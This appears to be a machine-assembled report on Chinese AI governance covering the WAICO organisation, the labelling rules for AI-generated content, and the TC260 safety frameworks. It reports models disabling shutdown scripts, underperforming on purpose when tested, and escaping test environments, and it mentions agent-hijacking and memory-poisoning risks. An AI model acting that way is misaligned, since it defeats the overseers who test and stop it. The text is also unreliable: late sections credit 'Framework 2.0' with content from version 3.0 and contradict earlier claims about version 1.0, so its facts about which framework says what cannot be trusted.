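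Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania followed a day later, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. By November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature did so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in remarks published by Xinhua that China would push to get the organization running. So at the end of 2026 WAICO was still mainly a formal agreement rather than a working organization.

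### What WAICO is for

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its mandate is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China. Any state may join. The Council can admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers and create subsidiary bodies and working groups.

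WAICO is outside the UN system, although its founders promise to support the UN's role. Xinhua reported in July 2026 that members would explore cooperation with the UN and regional organisations, so no formal link existed then.

WAICO has safety as an aim but not, so far, as a task. SESEC includes reducing risks and promoting safe, secure and trustworthy AI among its purposes. But Xinhua set out three priorities for its work:

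- building up developing countries' AI abilities through training, technical cooperation and joint research;
- matching supply with demand, including joint projects under the "AI Plus" label and shared open-source development;
- defending the UN Charter and supporting the UN's role in a fair system of global governance.

None of the three involves testing models, investigating incidents or agreeing on limits. The official summaries mention no power to inspect a developer or set binding rules, and Xinhua assured governments that membership would not bring "unnecessary" constraints on their own AI development. The Council could still create a working group on safety if the members wanted one, and the plan's ideas for sharing threat information or recognising each other's tests would be suitable work for it.

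### Who joined and who stayed out

According to SESEC, WAICO's first 37 members are 16 countries in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and all European Union members are absent. Thailand is also absent, although its prime minister spoke at the 2026 conference. Because China is the only member whose companies build the most advanced models, a WAICO agreement on frontier safety would apply to few frontier developers other than China's.

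Countries can join both WAICO and American-led initiatives. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement three weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has offered to host WAICO's regional office for Central Asia.

### Inclusion or influence

Chinese officials and scholars present WAICO as an answer to inequality. Yao Xu and colleagues write that a few countries and companies control most of the computing power, data and models, and that without cooperation the rest may remain suppliers of data and buyers of other people's products. The concentration is real, but China is among the countries that benefit from it. The UN's new scientific panel reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

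Xi backed the argument with an offer to provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries and bring China's Mazu early weather warning system to 30 nations over five years, according to Caixin Global. China will also set up AI application centres with groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 governance initiative and said that every nation needs a seat at the table.

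Other observers see a bid for influence. Tanner and colleagues think China wants to build an alternative set of institutions for AI governance. Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* interprets the launch as a sign that China is increasingly comfortable promoting non-Western governance goals, especially to developing countries. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Most members have limited technology of their own, and SESEC leaves open whether they will get real pluralism or end up adopting Chinese-led standards.

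China also has a commercial interest in the organisation, because matching supply with demand will often mean matching Chinese suppliers with foreign customers. Malaysia, a founding member, is an example. Yao Xu and colleagues describe it as the first country in Southeast Asia with a sovereign AI system covering every layer of the technology, but the Malaysian company Skyvast Cloud runs its infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models. Malaysia gains control over its data and a cheap alternative to American services, but comes to depend on China for hardware. Yao Xu and colleagues also warn that cooperation should not create new forms of dependency.

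China's offer can help its partners and also serve China's own interests. The lack of attention to severe risks is the more serious weakness for safety, and China is not solely to blame for it. Organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions before the first UN dialogue on AI. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group that ranked help building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. An organisation made up only of governments, most of them from poorer countries, is likely to have the same priorities.

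### What became of the Action Plan

The two UN bodies are the clearest example of something in the plan being put into practice. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and two chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel warned that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear it may be too late to act, and that reliable methods of control lag behind the growing abilities of AI agents. It deliberately made no policy recommendations. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and was the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN member states. It will meet again in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate beyond that session.

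China's Action Plan supported the UN dialogue but did little to bring it about, because UN members had already committed to it in the Global Digital Compact of 2024.

China acted more directly on development. Besides WAICO, it launched international initiatives on open-source AI and on "AI Plus" cooperation. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the state planning agency and other departments issued a new action plan for international cooperation on 17 July 2026, covering eight areas that include data, computing power and open-source development, as well as security governance. Unlike the 2025 plan, identifiable government departments issued this one, and they can at least direct their own staff and budgets.

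The closest thing to a follow-up on the plan's safety proposals is an initiative that CAICT launched in Geneva in July 2026. It invites organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and capacity to evaluate models, which could become a first step towards the shared testing in the plan. Mutual recognition was still an aspiration that month, when Guterres, visiting Shanghai, called for mutually recognised standards on model testing, risk identification and liability. WAICO's announced priorities do not include the plan's proposals for sharing threat information and responding to emergencies.

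## Labels for AI-generated content and the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

On 1 September 2025, the CAC's detailed rules requiring companies to label AI-generated content took effect. Two weeks later, TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework (Framework 2.0), which is voluntary and covers almost every risk from AI, including loss of control.

### Who has to label what

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued its labelling rules, the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), together with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. The covering notice is dated 7 March, and the CAC published the text a week later, which gave companies over five months to prepare. A national standard on labelling methods, GB 45438-2025, came out the same day and is mandatory, unlike the generative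 AI standards of April 2025.

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in China Law Translate's translation, distinguish two kinds of label. Explicit labels are those that people can see or hear. For text, an explicit label can be a notice at the beginning, middle or end. For audio, it can be a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm, and for video, a notice on the opening screen and near the player. If users can download the content, the file must also contain the explicit label.

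An implicit label is information for machines to read, stored in the file's metadata, the descriptive data in the file header. It must record that AI generated the content, the name or code of the company that provided the service, and a reference number for the item. Investigators may be able to use that number to trace a harmful video back to the service that made it.

Explicit labels are required only for content that could mislead or confuse the public, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2025). Implicit labels are required for generated files more broadly.

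App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check their labelling materials before listing it. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function.

### One video on a platform

Suppose someone makes a video of a flooded street with an online AI service and uploads it to a social media platform. The notice that viewers see depends on what the platform finds:

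- If the metadata still contains the implicit label, the platform tells viewers that the video is AI-generated.
- If the metadata contains no label but the uploader declares the video, the platform tells viewers that it may be AI-generated.
- If there is no label in the metadata and no declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it tells viewers that it suspects the video is AI-generated.

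In all three cases, the platform also adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata.

When an uploader declares that a video is AI-generated, the platform labels it only as something that "may be" AI-generated, because the platform cannot check the claim. The uploader knows how the video was made, but could declare genuine footage to be AI-made to discredit it.

In a fourth case, the metadata is empty, the uploader does not declare the content AI-generated and the platform detects nothing, so viewers see no notice. The measures do not set a minimum accuracy for detection.

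### Exceptions, enforcement and weak points

A provider may supply content without an explicit label if the user asks for it and the user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling. A film studio, for example, might not want a notice across its pictures. The provider must then keep records for at least six months, including who received the content. This exception does not cover implicit labels.

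The measures forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to offer tools for doing so. But metadata can also be lost in ordinary use. A screenshot or screen recording creates a new file without the original's metadata, and converting a video to another format may remove it. Digital watermarks, which are embedded in the picture or sound itself, can survive some of these changes, but the measures only encourage companies to use them.

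Open-weight models are another weak point. The labelling duties fall on online services, so when someone runs a model on their own computer, no company adds a label. That person must still declare that the output is AI-generated when posting it. If they don't, it will be labelled only if the platform detects it.

WeChat, Douyin, Weibo and Xiaohongshu, four of China's largest social platforms, introduced labels for AI-generated content when the measures took effect. This shows that the companies built the required functions, but not how much AI-generated content still appears without a label.

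The CAC began to put pressure on companies before the final text came out. On 21 February 2025, it announced that its annual Qinglang ("clear and bright") campaign against online abuses would focus on labelling, among other things, Inside Privacy reported. The measures contain no fines of their own, and regulators punish violations under existing laws. The CAC can also put pressure on companies when they register an algorithm or undergo a safety assessment, because they have to submit their labelling materials at that point.

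### How Framework 2.0 is built

China's national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of Framework 2.0 under the CAC's guidance, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. TC260 issued the framework as a technical document. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the contributors included Alibaba, Huawei, research laboratories, universities and state-linked technical bodies. Some of the companies that would have to follow any later standards therefore helped write the framework.

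The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 divides nearly thirty risks into three classes and pairs them with technical countermeasures. Inherent risks, such as hallucinations or biased training data, come from the technology itself. Application risks arise when people use AI carelessly or maliciously, for example in cyberattacks. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses and energy use.

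Sources disagree on whether the derivative class was new. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes it as an addition, while Geopolitechs attributes all three classes to version 1.0. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) supports SESEC, since it has only inherent and application risks. But version 1.0 already covered some of the new class's content, listing discrimination, disruption of the social order and AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future" as ethical risks of application. It does not list the electricity use of data centres or the loss of students' creativity as risks, although Geopolitechs attributes both to it.

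The safety advice is also organized differently. Version 1.0 addressed developers, service providers and users separately, while Framework 2.0 follows a system from research through deployment and operation to use. According to Geopolitechs, it contains over 30 measures, such as a way to return to an earlier version of a model and checks on other companies' tools before deployment. In the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Jiang (2025) called the update a shift from a static list of risks to a method for the full life cycle.

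Framework 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks by how intelligent the AI system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. The five levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

A hypothetical example, not from TC260, is a language model that summarises meetings for a small company. Its errors would inconvenience a few people, so the risk would probably be low. Using the same model as an agent to control a province's power grid would rank near the top of the scale, because the model would act more independently in a more dangerous setting, and a mistake could affect millions of people.

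Sheehan and Singer found the grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Its drafters expect each sector's regulators to adapt it. Grading by use makes sense for banks or hospitals, but it is less suited to a developer deciding whether to release a general-purpose model, because the developer cannot foresee every use. The framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July was better suited to that decision because it relied on tests of what a model can do.

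### Open weights, weapons, jobs and control

Many of the severe risks in Framework 2.0 were already in version 1.0, usually in less detail:

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Flaws in a foundation model can pass to models built on it; no separate entry for open weights | Flaws can spread through open models; criminals can more easily train malicious models |
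| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | AI greatly lowers the skill that non-experts need | Extremists and terrorists may obtain weapons knowledge through AI |
| Jobs | AI changes industries and traditional views on employment | Labour loses value in production, and demand for traditional labour falls significantly |
| Loss of control | AI may copy itself, seek power and try to seize control | People keep the final decision; operators can stop a system in extreme situations |

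Sheehan and Singer considered Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. But they found its remedy unsatisfying, because the drafters proposed only to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. The criticism is fair, since such an assessment could help a company that unknowingly builds on a faulty model but would not stop a criminal from deliberately retraining a model for misuse. To prevent that, developers would have to act before release, for example by testing how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards.

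Framework 2.0 acknowledges that a model can contain dangerous knowledge about weapons and that terrorists might obtain it through "retrieval-augmented generation", in which a model looks up documents while answering. One countermeasure, which appeared in almost the same words in version 1.0, is to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data. This would not be enough on its own, because a model that can look up documents may find the material elsewhere.

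Framework 2.0 is much blunter about jobs than the first version. It also warns that relying on AI could weaken people's ability to learn, do research and create, and that users could become emotionally dependent on humanlike systems. These concerns are in tension with the AI Plus plan, which supports AI in teaching and companionship apps.

A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with loss of control. It calls for human control at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, it suggests "one-click control" and circuit breakers that cut off the system. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important updates.

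Final human authority provides little control if an agent makes thousands of decisions a minute and a person approves them without review. A circuit breaker works only if the system cannot disable it and somebody notices the problem in time to use it.

### A roadmap for China or a message to the world?

There is some evidence that Framework 2.0 was mainly diplomacy, in which case it would reveal little about what China's regulators planned to do. TC260 presented version 1.0 as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, both versions came with an official English translation, and Framework 2.0 calls for countries to share information on AI threats.

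Sheehan and Singer nevertheless concluded that the framework was primarily a domestic roadmap. The CAC released it during China's Cybersecurity Week, an event for a domestic audience, rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where China promoted cooperation on adopting AI. Version 1.0 had also led to work on standards within months. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft list of the current and future standards needed to put that version into practice, and some labelling standards later took effect.

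Labelling is weaker evidence than the timing and follow-up work suggest. Version 1.0 called for clear labels on AI output, but the labelling measures cite earlier binding rules on synthetic media and generative AI as their basis, so the CAC would probably have needed a labelling standard anyway. The grading system is a better test because Framework 2.0 introduced it.

Sheehan and Singer also compared the framework with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary too. They expected China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulation much faster than the United States would, but they thought political content would remain the priority of China's binding rules.

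### From framework to standard

Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications. Such a standard could give regulators a common scale, but the call for drafters only starts the process.

In January 2026, TC260's secretariat published draft general guidance on the security of AI applications and asked for comments. The drafters included data centres linked to the health, education and emergency management ministries, two of the largest state banks, and companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Xiaomi. This mix suggests that TC260 was trying to involve the sectors, as Framework 2.0 had proposed. But the document is a practice guide, which offers advice on applying standards and is not itself a standard.

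TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, again at Cybersecurity Week. The drafters this time included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre under the CAC, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). They kept the three classes of risk and the grading principles.

The biggest change concerns agents. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained that models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so their actions now had effects in the physical world. The longest appendix in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is a separate risk management framework for agents. The risks described in the main text include agents with too many permissions, attackers who hijack an agent's goal or tamper with its tools, and false information in an agent's memory.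 Another group of risks concerns robots and other embodied AI, which can injure people when a model misjudges its surroundings.

Framework 2.0 also treats loss of control as something that has begun to happen. Citing industry reports, it describes models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The main generative AI standard of April 2025 does not cover such behaviour. The shutdown cases also expose the weakness of the circuit breakers that Framework 2.0 proposes.

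The framework's preface goes further, warning that AI was already showing signs of improving itself and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control. Zheng Nanning gave almost the same warning at the World AI Conference in July 2025.

Framework 2.0 now acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and that a developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders have difficulty checking their safety mechanisms. Like version 1.0, it lists foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software, a risk that falls under the broader meaning of *anquan* but would not count as AI safety abroad.

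Framework 2.0 is still voluntary. Wen expects it to serve as a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising products, so a company could have practical reasons to comply before any binding standard exists.

Regulators need reliable tests for that. Framework 2.0 had called for an AI safety assessment system, but a year later the work was unfinished. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report carried by China's national radio (CNR), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that compliance testing still needed improvement. He said regular professional tests were urgently needed to check for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by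 regulators.
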